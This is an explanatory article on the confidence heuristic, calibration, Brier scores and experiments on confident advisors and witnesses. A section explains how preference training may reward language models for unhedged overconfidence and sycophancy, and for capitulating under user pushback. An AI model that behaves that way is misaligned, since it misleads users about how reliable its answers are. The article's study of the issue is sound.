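# The confidence heuristic and the social rewards for overconfident advisors

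## What are the confidence heuristic, calibration and overconfidence?

The confidence heuristic is the habit of judging how much an advisor knows, or how often they are right, by how confident they sound. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1990s in people who choose financial advisors, assess witnesses or settle a question with a partner. It now also matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. If those people prefer confident answers, the models may learn to give them.

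Suppose two advisors answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a share will rise within the year, and each is right 70% of the time. One always says "70% sure", which matches their accuracy, and the other always says "95% sure", which exceeds it. The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer proved right and 0 if it proved wrong. Lower scores are better. The first advisor scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the second scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725.

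So the second advisor sounds more expert but gives worse information. An advisor who said "50%" to every question would score 0.25, so the 95% figure is worse than no figure at all. Clients who act on that figure are harmed. A client who believes it should accept a bet that wins £1 when the advisor is right and loses £10 when the advisor is wrong, but because the advisor is right only 70% of the time, the bet loses £2.30 on average.

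Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. When a perfectly calibrated person claims 80% confidence, they are right 80% of the time. The first advisor is perfectly calibrated, and the second is 25 points too confident. But the first advisor is not much use either, because saying "70%" every time gives the client no way to tell the good calls from the bad ones. A third advisor might also be right 70% of the time overall, but say "90%" on half of the questions and be right on 90% of those, and say "50%" on the rest and be right on half of them. This advisor's Brier score would be 0.17. Unlike the first, the third advisor shows discrimination, which means being surer when right than when wrong.

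Calibration and discrimination need separate measures. For calibration, researchers often sort answers into bins by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, which gives the expected calibration error. For discrimination, they use the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (the area under the curve, or AUROC). A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. On multiple-choice questions its AUROC was 0.778, a modest separation of right from wrong, but its confidence still exceeded its accuracy.

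### Three forms of overconfidence

The 95% advisor is overconfident in the sense that confidence exceeds accuracy. Researchers have also used the word in other senses, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the literature into three forms. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among other people, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in a class where half the others beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When experimenters ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain quantities such as the length of the Nile, the ranges are so narrow that they contain the right answer less than half of the time. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy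 found dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and only 5% with overplacement.

The three kinds of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but rank themselves too high. Moore and Healy attribute this to people knowing their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose a student expects five out of ten on a quiz, but the quiz is hard and everyone gets two. Her gut feeling afterwards is that she got two, but it could be wrong, so she moves part of the way back towards five and guesses three. She knows even less about her classmates, since the quiz may have felt hard only because she had a bad day, so she stays closer to five and guesses four for them. She has overestimated her own score and underplaced herself, even though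 her reasoning is sound. (These figures follow from Bayes' rule if she is equally uncertain about the quiz's difficulty, her own form and her gut feeling.) On an easy quiz where everyone gets eight, the same reasoning gives seven for herself and six for the others, so both errors reverse.

Overprecision is the most persistent form of overconfidence in Moore and Healy's account. It also seems to change with age differently from the other forms. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that people become more certain of their own judgement as they get older, but found little evidence that overestimation or overplacement also increases.

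On a single question with two possible answers, overestimation and overprecision are indistinguishable, because being too sure of an answer means both overrating one's performance and being too certain of one's belief. The 95% advisor therefore shows both. This advisor may or may not also overplace, since someone can claim 95% confidence and still think a competing firm does better.

### When confidence is a good cue

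Thomas and McFadyen introduced the term "confidence heuristic" in a 1995 game-theoretic model, and Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, later coined the same phrase independently. The model assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know, that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive, and that both sides want the same outcome. Under these assumptions, following the more confident speaker seems sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava has heard from her sister that one is much better, and Ben has heard nothing. If Ava sounds surer, Ben does well to go along with her, even if she never says why.

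Pulford and colleagues then tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence persuades others. In their third experiment, pairs of people judged the sizes of simple shapes and earned money for getting the answer right together, but only one member of each pair had strong evidence on a given trial. That member persuaded the other on 85% of trials, while the member with weak evidence did so on about 10%. The effect was as strong over text messages as face to face, so tone of voice and posture cannot explain most of it. Timing seems to have mattered more. The member with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and people who suggested answers first more often also persuaded more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak.

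Either of the model's conditions on the speaker can fail. An advisor may be sure without knowing. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) point out in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that in many perceptual tasks people are more often right when they feel surer, but this correlation is within one person. An advisor who says "95%" is not necessarily more likely to be right than another who says "70%", as the opening example shows. The shape experiment also showed a slight sign of this problem, because among people with weak evidence, those who scored higher on dominance and lower on openness were more persuasive.

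The other condition is that the advisor has no reason to misrepresent how sure he is. A used-car dealer who swears that a car has five good years left probably knows more than the buyer, but the buyer is right to discount the claim. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, reran the shape task with conflicting interests. Each player stood to win £30 in a prize draw if both chose the right shape, but £60 if she alone did. The better-informed player opened with the right answer on 63% of trials, held back on 31% and opened with a lie on 6%. The most common trick was to seem less sure than one was, which left the partner to make a poor guess. Both understating and exaggerating confidence break its link to knowledge, but exaggeration matters more for advisors who want others to follow them.

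Listeners who can check advisors' records have some protection against overconfident ones. According to the calibration hypothesis, listeners reward confidence only when it is warranted and punish it when it proves wrong. This requires feedback on whether the advice was correct, and listeners often get it years late or never.

### How experiments measure the weight of advice

Most of the evidence on advice comes from judge-advisor experiments. A person, the judge, answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. With numerical questions the researcher can compute the weight of advice:

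(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is how far a judge moves from their own estimate towards the advisor's, as a share of the gap between them. If a judge puts two cities 400 km apart, hears 600 km from an advisor and settles on 460 km, the weight is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Judges moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those whose description suggested good advice. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either one, so moving about halfway is a reasonable standard when neither side is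 known to be better, but people mostly move less than that.

Judges who use advice differently can have the same average weight. A judge who ignores seven of ten pieces of advice and fully adopts the other three has the same mean weight as one who moves 30% of the way toward the advice each time. A high weight also doesn't show that the advice deserved it, because the weight measures only influence. The accuracy of the final answer has to be checked separately.

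Two-option questions require another version. Pescetelli and Yeung flashed two boxes of dots on a screen for 160 milliseconds and asked which held more. Participants marked their answer on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right", heard a recorded advisor say either "I'm sure" or "I think" it was on one side, and then marked the scale again. The shift along the scale shows how much the advice influenced them. Half of the participants also heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other half got no feedback. Because the experimenters scripted the advisors, they could set accuracy and expressed confidence independently, which is hard to do with real people.

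### What a language model's confidence can mean

We can at least suppose that a human advisor's words reflect a feeling of certainty, but a language model's "confidence" can refer to several measurable things, which can differ. One is the probability the model gives to an answer. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and at each step assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the probability of an answer can be computed from these. Another is the percentage the model states when asked how confident it is. A third is the tone of its wording, in particular whether it hedges, that is, uses phrases that lower the expressed certainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give Canberra a probability of 0.55 and Sydney 0.40, state that it is "95% confident", and write "The capital is Canberra" without a hedge. A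 user who sees only that sentence can't tell that the two probabilities were close.

According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. But token probabilities may not show what a model "really" believes, because they depend on the context in which they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and measured the probability of the same answers in different contexts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the chance that it was right. The models were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set by the first measure, but overconfident in all 20 by the second.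 Discrimination, or how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, also rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The stated percentages scored 0.702, so the choice of context can decide which signal looks better. The shift also appeared in four larger models. Claims about what a model "knows" internally therefore need to specify how it was measured.

Tone is even vaguer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) chooses its hedges using a meta-analysis of the probabilities people assign to 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", but such averages hide wide disagreement. For "I believe the answer is apple", *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) considers both 30% and 70% reasonable readings.

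### Preference training and changes of mind

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually put it through preference training, which makes it more likely to give responses that people, or a model of their choices, prefer. In the classic procedure, the model writes two responses to the same request and a person marks the better one. People are too slow to judge every response that training requires, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons. It scores each response, and a larger gap between two scores means that a person is more likely to choose the higher-scoring response. An algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it started. Other methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. All these methods train the model to produce responses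 that people prefer, and this favours accuracy only as far as the people comparing responses can recognise an accurate answer. If they use the confidence heuristic, they may be more likely to choose a response when it leaves out a hedge. They may also favour responses that share their opinions, which would encourage sycophancy, the practice of endorsing a user's stated or implied view when evidence or accuracy does not support it.

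Steadfastness is keeping an answer after a user objects to it, whether or not that is justified. Capitulation is giving up the answer because of the objection, without evidence that warrants the change. Firmness is how far the probability of the model's preferred answer exceeds those of its rivals before anyone objects. In the Canberra example this lead is 0.15, which is small for a model that outputs "95%".

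Keeping an answer can be a mistake, and so can changing it. A model corrects itself when it drops a wrong answer because the user produced a good source. If it drops the answer because the user wrote "are you sure?", it has capitulated, even though its new answer may be right, and the same pressure might have made it drop a right answer. How much an objection should move anyone depends on how much more likely the objection is when the answer is wrong than when it is right. People misjudge this in both directions. In the shape task with shared interests, the partners with weak evidence mostly yielded, and were right to. When interests conflicted, about a fifth of the honest opening suggestions failed to persuade the partner, who then wrote down the wrong shape.

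## Do people prefer overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones?

Formulas such as the Brier score favour forecasters whose stated probabilities match how often events happen, but people who use forecasts judge forecasters by other standards. In *Good probabilistic forecasters*, Yates and colleagues (1996) found that these "consumers" cared whether a forecast was categorically correct, meaning that it favoured the outcome that occurred. Consumers also paid special attention to how extreme a forecast was, or how close to 0% or 100%. They wanted good explanations too, and their ratings depended on how the relevant information was displayed.

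Clients who counted only correct calls would rate a bold advisor and a cautious one equally if both had the same number, but clients who also consider how extreme the forecasts were can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose that two advisors each make the right call on 17 of 24 stocks, and that one always says "90%" while the other always says "70%". The 90% forecast is closer to the outcome on the 17 correct calls and further from it on the seven wrong ones, so a client who checks after each stock which advisor came closer will see the bold one win by 17 to 7. But the bold advisor has the worse Brier score, 0.243 against 0.207, because the large amount it loses on the seven wrong calls outweighs the small amount it gains on each of the 17 correct ones.

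### Two financial advisors

Price and Stone tested whether people prefer forecasters who make extreme judgements. In each of three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme advisor was overconfident, meaning that stated confidence exceeded accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three experiments.

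Price and Stone asked students which of two financial advisors they would rather hire. Both advisors had correctly predicted the outcomes of the same number of stocks out of 24, but one was overconfident. Two thirds of the students chose the overconfident advisor, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, a Wake Forest University press release that came out before the paper. Wesson (2005), in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this literature, puts the share in the published paper at 74%. The two figures may come from different experiments or samples. On either figure, between a quarter and a third of the students chose the other advisor. Price and Stone considered whether these students saw extreme confidence as overcompensation, or moderate confidence as honesty, but according to Wesson they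 found no evidence for either.

The most important feature of the design is that the advisors made the same number of correct calls. Outside the laboratory, confident advisors may also know more, so clients who prefer them could be responding to that knowledge. Here the extreme advisor was right no more often, so the students must have responded to the confidence itself or to something they inferred from it.

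In Price and Stone's second and third experiments, an advisor's confidence affected how knowledgeable participants thought the advisor was. In the third, it also affected how many correct judgements they thought the advisor had made. Both beliefs were related to which advisor participants preferred. This supports the idea that confidence makes advisors seem more knowledgeable and accurate, and that people prefer them for this reason. The evidence for the second step is weaker, because Price and Stone varied the advisors' confidence but did not separately vary participants' beliefs about them. Participants who already preferred the more confident advisor might have credited him with more correct judgements afterwards.

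They also built a quantitative model of the preferences, which assumes that people use the confidence heuristic and captures the basic pattern of results. This fit shows that the heuristic could produce the observed preferences, but other habits could too. A client who kept the 17-to-7 tally described above might overestimate the bold advisor's record without first assuming that confident people know more.

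In the third experiment, people with a high need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone engages in and enjoys thinking, preferred the extreme advisor more strongly. So did people who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism. The need-for-cognition result suggests that people don't use the heuristic to avoid thinking hard. It is surprising because psychologists usually expect people with a high need for cognition to attend to the content of a message and care less about surface cues such as the speaker's confidence.

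More recent work on thinking style suggests the opposite. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) covers financial advice, product performance and sports results. It found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, both when they rated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters. The difference disappeared when other cues suggested that the situation was highly certain. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, so both results can be right, but together they make it hard to say that more thinking reduces people's preference for confident advisors.

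The same research also found that when advisors made several predictions, audiences took variation in their confidence as a sign of expertise, and an advisor could look more expert by lowering average confidence while varying it more. This inference is partly reasonable, because an advisor who can tell which predictions are more likely to be right will be more confident in some than in others. But an advisor could also vary the figures at random, and then the client would learn nothing from the variation.

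### Pairs in which one person knows more

Pulford and colleagues objected that research like Price and Stone's had typically used hypothetical decisions with no money at stake, and had mostly ignored whether confident people know more. In their three experiments, the last of which the previous section described, they paid pairs of students to reach the right answer together.

In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs, playing witnesses to a crime. Each looked at a computer-generated likeness of the culprit and at the same nine photographs of suspects. One witness had a good likeness and the other had one that strongly resembled none of the photographs, but neither could see the other's. They talked for up to two minutes, and then each wrote down a choice. They earned 40p each if both chose the culprit, 20p each if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different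 people. The second experiment kept these payments but used the shape task, in which the informed partner's target shape was close in size to one of the two options and the other partner's was midway between them.

| Experiment | Students | Task | Mean confidence out of 100, strong / weak evidence | Trials on which the partner went along, strong / weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Faces, nine options | 70 / 57 | 61% / 32% |
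| 2 | 82 | Shapes, two options | 84 / 68 | 86% / 8% |
| 3 | 78 | Shapes, in person or by text | 82 / 71 | 85% / 10% |

In each experiment, people with better evidence were more confident and more influential. In a pilot study for the face task, people who saw the poor likenesses and had nobody to consult picked the culprit 7% of the time. After a conversation with a better-informed partner, the figure was 60%. Assertiveness, gender and the other personal traits that Pulford and colleagues measured in the first two experiments did not significantly affect who persuaded whom.

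The better-informed partner did not always prevail, however. People with a good likeness picked the culprit 73% of the time when alone and 66% of the time after talking to a less-informed partner, so some of them let their partners talk them out of the right answer. The 32% in the table probably overstates how often this happened, because a pair that settled on the wrong face counted as a success for the partner with weak evidence even if the partner with the good likeness had never been convinced by it. Pairs also spent much of their two minutes comparing ears, eyebrows and earrings. Pulford and colleagues concluded that people rely more on confidence when they cannot easily put their reasons into words, as when judging the size of a shape. They also noted, only as a possible trend, that the informed partner was less persuasive on faces where the pilot study implied a confidence gap of less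 than about 25 points.

The experiments do not isolate confidence as the cause of persuasion. Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence but measured confidence after the pair had talked and chosen. By then the less-informed partner had usually adopted the other's answer, which presumably made them surer of it. The agreement may also have made the informed partner more confident. In the third experiment, people with strong evidence who persuaded their partners more often also reported more confidence, but that confidence could have been either a cause or a result of the persuasion. Pairs who communicated by text usually didn't discuss how confident they were, so the main cue was probably who suggested an answer first. A quick answer may be a sign of confidence, but a partner with no evidence for a different answer might accept it for that reason alone.

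The payments also gave partners good reason to give way and agree on an answer, even if neither sounded sure. In the pilot for the shape task, people with strong evidence were right about 90% of the time and people with weak evidence 53% of the time. Partners who disagreed got nothing, but each could expect about 38p if they settled on the better-informed partner's choice and about 31p if they settled on the other's. Confidence, or a cue such as answering first, helped them decide whose answer to use.

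For this reason, the effect sizes need careful reading. In the second experiment, the difference in persuasion between strong and weak evidence had a Cohen's *d* of 3.95. This statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. But the task had only three possible outcomes. The pair could adopt the informed partner's answer (86%), adopt the other partner's answer (8%) or disagree (6%), so whenever one partner persuaded, the other failed to. Because the pair had so much to lose by disagreeing, any reliable sign of who knew more would have produced a large gap between the first two percentages.

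### Persuasion, perceived competence and preference

These studies support three different claims: that people adopt confident advisors' answers, that they judge those advisors competent, and that they hire them. Researchers often cite the studies together as evidence that people like confident advisors, but someone can adopt a confident colleague's answer just to avoid a long argument, without thinking her especially competent, or can think her competent and still hire somebody else.

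The first claim is that confidence persuades. Pulford and colleagues support it only indirectly, since the people who persuaded in their experiments also had better evidence. Wesson describes a more direct test by Zarnoth and Sniezek, who measured how often groups adopted their most confident member's answer. Pairs adopted it 89% of the time when it was right and 62% when it was wrong, while groups of five did so 85% and 40% of the time. Confident members therefore had considerable influence even when they were mistaken, though less than when they were right, and the drop was larger in groups of five. The study didn't manipulate confidence, so confident members may also have differed from the others in how they argued.

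More confidence does not always bring more influence. Wesson cites a 1971 experiment by London, McSeveney and Tropper in which an argument about a legal case was most persuasive when the speaker expressed medium confidence. Listeners became more antagonistic as the speaker grew more confident. All the participants were women judging a single case, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. Zarnoth and Sniezek later found that confident speakers were more persuasive than unconfident ones when the argument was strong, but less persuasive when it was weak. This suggests that confidence reduces a speaker's influence when listeners can see that the argument doesn't justify it.

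There is better evidence for the second claim, that confidence makes an advisor seem more competent. Price and Stone varied confidence while keeping the number of correct calls equal, and people still thought the more confident advisor knew more. Wesson found a similar result using everyday phrases instead of percentages. Speakers who sounded surer seemed more competent, but people liked them less when they sounded too sure. Results for the same advisor may therefore differ depending on whether a study measures perceived competence or how much participants would enjoy working with him.

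An advisor can also sound confident without claiming that the outcome is certain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and made a forecast. Advisors who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones, in line with earlier research. But participants didn't rate advisors lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. An advisor who says "there is a 70% chance that this team will win" can sound as if she has done the analysis, unlike one who says "I'm not sure, but I think this team will win". The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when an advisor who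 otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

The third claim is that people prefer a confident advisor who is less accurate. Price and Stone's experiments support this only if "less accurate" means worse calibrated. Their extreme advisor gave worse probabilities than the moderate one but made the same number of correct calls about stocks. The design could not show that people would hire an advisor who is visibly wrong more often, which would be a stronger and more worrying result.

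Even the weaker form of the claim has limits. When Gaertig and Simmons asked people to choose between an advisor who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, more chose the latter. This doesn't necessarily contradict Price and Stone, because the comparisons differ. Price and Stone compared two advisors who both gave probabilities, one more extreme than the other, while Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that admitted uncertainty with advice that didn't. A client could reasonably be more impressed by 90% than by 70%, and still think that anyone who claims to know the result of a football match for certain is bluffing.

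Researchers now usually treat the confidence heuristic as established. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, write that people infer accuracy from confidence even though the two are weakly related or unrelated, and even when advisors inflate their confidence on purpose. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisees are more likely to choose advisors who give more precise estimates. They are more cautious about overconfidence, saying that people prefer overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones "at least when accuracy feedback is not easily available", a condition that matters for whether the preference is a mistake.

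### When is it reasonable to choose the surer advisor?

A client who knows only how sure two advisors sound must choose between them on that basis or at random. Suppose half of all advisors are informed and make the right call 80% of the time, while the other half are right 55% of the time. Suppose 60% of the informed advisors sound sure, compared with 40% of the uninformed ones. Then 60% of the advisors who sound sure are informed, and those who sound sure are right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for those who sound unsure. Choosing an advisor who sounds sure over one who doesn't therefore raises the client's chance of getting the right call by five percentage points.

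Now suppose that the advisors who sound sure all say "90%" but are right 70% of the time. They are overconfident by 20 points, but the client is still right to prefer them to the others if the others are right less often. So a preference for overconfident advisors does not by itself prove that people are irrational. The client gains nothing from this preference if uninformed advisors learn to sound sure as often as informed ones, because confidence then carries no information. If confidence and accuracy are as weakly related as Haran and Weisel say, the gain is usually small, but the client also loses little by relying on confidence when there is nothing better to go on.

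Wesson reports that the students in Price and Stone's experiments received feedback on the advisors' judgements, so in principle they could have compared each advisor's stated confidence with the results. Forecasts for 24 stocks are enough for this comparison if someone keeps count, because a well-calibrated advisor who says "90%" every time would get 17 or fewer right less than 1% of the time. A mismatch is harder to notice while reading one forecast after another, especially if the percentages vary. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspect that participants found it harder to assess calibration in Price and Stone's experiments than in studies where overconfident witnesses lost credibility.

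Whether the students made a mistake depends on what they believed and what they wanted the advisor for. Price and Stone found that confidence raised people's estimates of how many judgements an advisor had got right. The two advisors had the same number right, so anyone who thought the extreme one had more was wrong. This is the clearest error in the experiments, but it concerns the advisors' past record and doesn't show that hiring the extreme advisor was a bad decision.

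A client may have reason to favour the more confident advisor even after correctly counting how often each was right. Suppose she expects confident advisors to be right 80% of the time and cautious ones 70%, and gives each expectation as much weight as ten observed calls. She then sees each advisor get 17 of 24 calls right. She should now expect the confident advisor to be right about 74% of the time (25 out of 34) and the cautious one about 71% (24 out of 34). The equal records shrink the difference, and with enough further calls it would become negligible. Her preference is justified only if her starting view was reasonable, which depends on how closely confidence follows knowledge among the advisors she is likely to meet.

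A client might also find extreme forecasts easier to use. Sah and colleagues cite Keren and Teigen's suggestion that people like extreme confidence because it creates sharper contrasts, particularly when there are only two outcomes. A client deciding whether to buy a share may find "90%" and "10%" more helpful than "60%" and "40%". If she only needs to know which outcome an advisor favors, and two advisors favor the correct outcome equally often, she loses nothing by hiring the more confident advisor.

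A client loses if she treats an extreme advisor's figures as real probabilities and uses them to decide how much to invest. If those figures are simply a moderate advisor's figures pushed further from 50%, they contain the same information, and a client who knows that "90%" from this advisor means 70% can correct for the exaggeration. But a client who has misjudged the advisor's record is unlikely to make the right correction.

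An experiment by Paese and Kinnaly, which Wesson also describes, gives some idea of what people lose when advisors are overconfident. Participants chose between two answers to each question, then answered again after seeing a speaker's answers with confidence ratings that were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants' accuracy improved more with well-calibrated ratings than with overconfident ones when the speaker was often wrong, and more than with underconfident ones when the speaker was usually right, because underconfident ratings led people to pass over good answers. Participants had used the ratings to decide when to follow the speaker, so they did better when the ratings matched how much the speaker knew.

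## When does overconfidence cost an advisor trust?

An overconfident advisor is right less often than she claims, so clients who keep track of her advice should eventually notice. The calibration hypothesis predicts that they will then trust her less than an advisor who made the same mistakes while sounding unsure. Psychologists first tested this with witnesses to accidents and crimes, and later with advisors whose clients earned money for accurate answers.

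### Witnesses who make a mistake

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which college students judged witnesses as jurors would. The British Psychological Society's magazine, *The Psychologist*, describes one about a car accident with a confident witness and an unconfident one. At first the students found the confident witness more credible. After they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, unrelated to the accident itself, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

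This reversal can be reasonable. Suppose one witness says she is certain and another says she is fairly sure, and a juror thinks each has an 80% chance of being a good judge of her own memory. Good judges are right 95% of the time when they say they are certain and 75% of the time when they say they are fairly sure, while poor judges are right half the time whatever they say. Before any mistake, the juror should give the first witness an 86% chance of being right and the second 70%. After each makes one mistake, Bayes' rule lowers these figures to 63% and 67%. The first witness's mistake is stronger evidence that she is a poor judge, because good judges are wrong only 5% of the time when they say they are certain, compared with 25% when they say they are fairly sure.

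MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on whether a witness had been sure when right and unsure when wrong, not on confidence or accuracy alone. The researchers concluded that people treat confidence as a valid cue when they know nothing else about a speaker, but stop relying on it once they can see how well it matches the facts.

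Employers may respond in the same way. In a 2011 study by Tenney and Spellman, people at first preferred overconfident job applicants to modest ones, but passed them over after learning that they had exaggerated a crucial skill, even though the modest applicants were no more skilled. Young children seem not to make this adjustment. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney, Small and colleagues, 2011), five- and six-year-olds judged speakers by their confidence and accuracy, but only adults also considered whether the two matched.

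### Feedback that is free, missing or for sale

In the witness experiments, participants judged hypothetical cases and could easily see who had been wrong about what. Sah and colleagues wanted to know why these results differed from Price and Stone's, in which students preferred the overconfident advisor even though they received feedback. Sah and colleagues rewarded participants for accuracy and varied the advisor's confidence and accuracy independently.

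In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They divided their probability among 14 ten-pound bands, read advice from someone who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could then revise their estimate. On average, confident advisors claimed to be 95% sure of a band, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisors always named the correct band, while inaccurate ones always missed by two to four bands. Participants saw the person's true weight after each of these photographs. For five more photographs, all the advisors gave correct advice without stating their confidence, and participants got no feedback.

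Participants then rated their advisor's competence, reliability and similar qualities. Confident advisors scored higher than less confident ones when they were accurate (4.00 vs. 3.67 out of 5), but lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 vs. 2.84). The calibration hypothesis predicts this pattern.

But participants did not reward calibration for its own sake. An advisor who says "30%" and is right five times out of five is underconfident by 70 points, while one who says "30%" and is wrong every time is overconfident by 30 points. The accurate advisor scored much higher. In the second study, when feedback was free, sounding unsure did not significantly reduce accurate advisors' credibility (4.27 against 4.41). People seem to care most about whether an advisor was right, and to mind overconfidence more than underconfidence.

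Confident advisors who were wrong lost more credibility than hesitant advisors who were wrong, but not reliably more influence. In Sah and colleagues' first study, participants moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisors' estimates and 54% of the way towards inaccurate ones', and the advisor's confidence made no significant difference. These figures may overstate how much participants followed advice, because the researchers calculated them from absolute distances, so a participant who moved away from the advice also counted as persuaded.

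The second study divided 377 people into three groups and gave each person five photographs. One group learned for free how accurate the advisor had been, one could buy this information, and one learned nothing. When feedback was free, participants again rated inaccurate advisors as more credible if they had been unconfident (2.98) than if they had been confident (2.39). Without feedback, participants rated confident advisors as more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 to 3.20), whether or not the advisors were accurate. Participants moved 93% of the way towards confident advisors' estimates and 60% of the way towards unconfident advisors' estimates.

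Participants without feedback were more cautious in rating advisors than in following their advice. They gave confident, accurate advisors about 3.5 for credibility, below the 4.41 that the same advisors received when feedback confirmed their accuracy. But they followed the advice just as closely, moving 89% of the way towards it, compared with 84% for participants with feedback. They may have had little choice, since a photograph of someone's head and shoulders gives few clues to weight. A client with nothing better to go on might also doubt an advisor's confidence and still act on the advice.

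In the third group, participants had to give up one lottery ticket to get feedback on a photograph, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. They bought feedback only about 22% of the time, and more than half never did. Confident advisors were again more persuasive, moving participants 77% of the way towards their advice, compared with 54% for unconfident advisors. The difference came from participants who never bought feedback, who moved 83% of the way towards confident advisors and 42% towards unconfident ones. Those who bought feedback moved about 67% of the way towards both. But participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may already have been less impressed by confidence.

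Participants were also less likely to check confident advisors. Only 35% of those with a confident advisor ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. This is understandable, because people expect to gain little from checking advice they think is right. But the lack of checking protects confident advisors, who are the easiest to expose. A calibrated advisor who says "95%" is wrong once in 20 times, so one error is already suspicious, while an advisor who says "30%" should be wrong most of the time.

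### Confidence as a commitment

The calibration hypothesis attributes lost trust to what listeners learn about a speaker's judgement. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, propose that confidence also commits a speaker to her message. A speaker who sounds sure accepts a greater loss of reputation if her message proves unreliable. Because speakers can mislead, listeners need a reason to believe them, and this risk provides one.

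In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident advisor. They were more likely to follow the confident advisor, but after learning that the advice had been wrong, they trusted the unconfident one more. Since the advice was the same, the reversal depended on how confidently each advisor had given it. The result matches the witness experiments, and either explanation can account for it.

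The commitment account also predicts that a speaker who is wrong will lose more trust if listeners believed her because she sounded sure than if they believed her for another reason, such as her competence. Vullioud and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one of which is among the three above. Participants chose between two advisors who differed in either confidence or competence, and tended to follow the more confident or more competent one. When the advice was wrong, advisors chosen for their confidence lost more trust than those chosen for their competence.

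This result fits the idea of a broken promise, but ordinary learning could also produce it. If people have good evidence that an advisor is competent, one mistake should change their opinion of her only a little. It should matter more if they know only that she sounded sure, because the mistake is then most of what they know about her. A stronger test would give listeners equally strong reasons to trust both advisors and vary only whether those reasons included the advisor's confidence.

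The two explanations also differ in what an advisor could do to limit the damage. If listeners are learning about her judgement from the error, she can recover by showing that it was unusual. If they are holding her to a promise, it may matter more whether she made one, which she can deny if she never clearly committed herself.

### A confident manner without a confident claim

People can show confidence through a loud voice or a relaxed posture without making a specific claim. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that people who acted confident kept their status even after others learned how they had really performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suggested that such people escape punishment because they can plausibly deny having been confident about the task.

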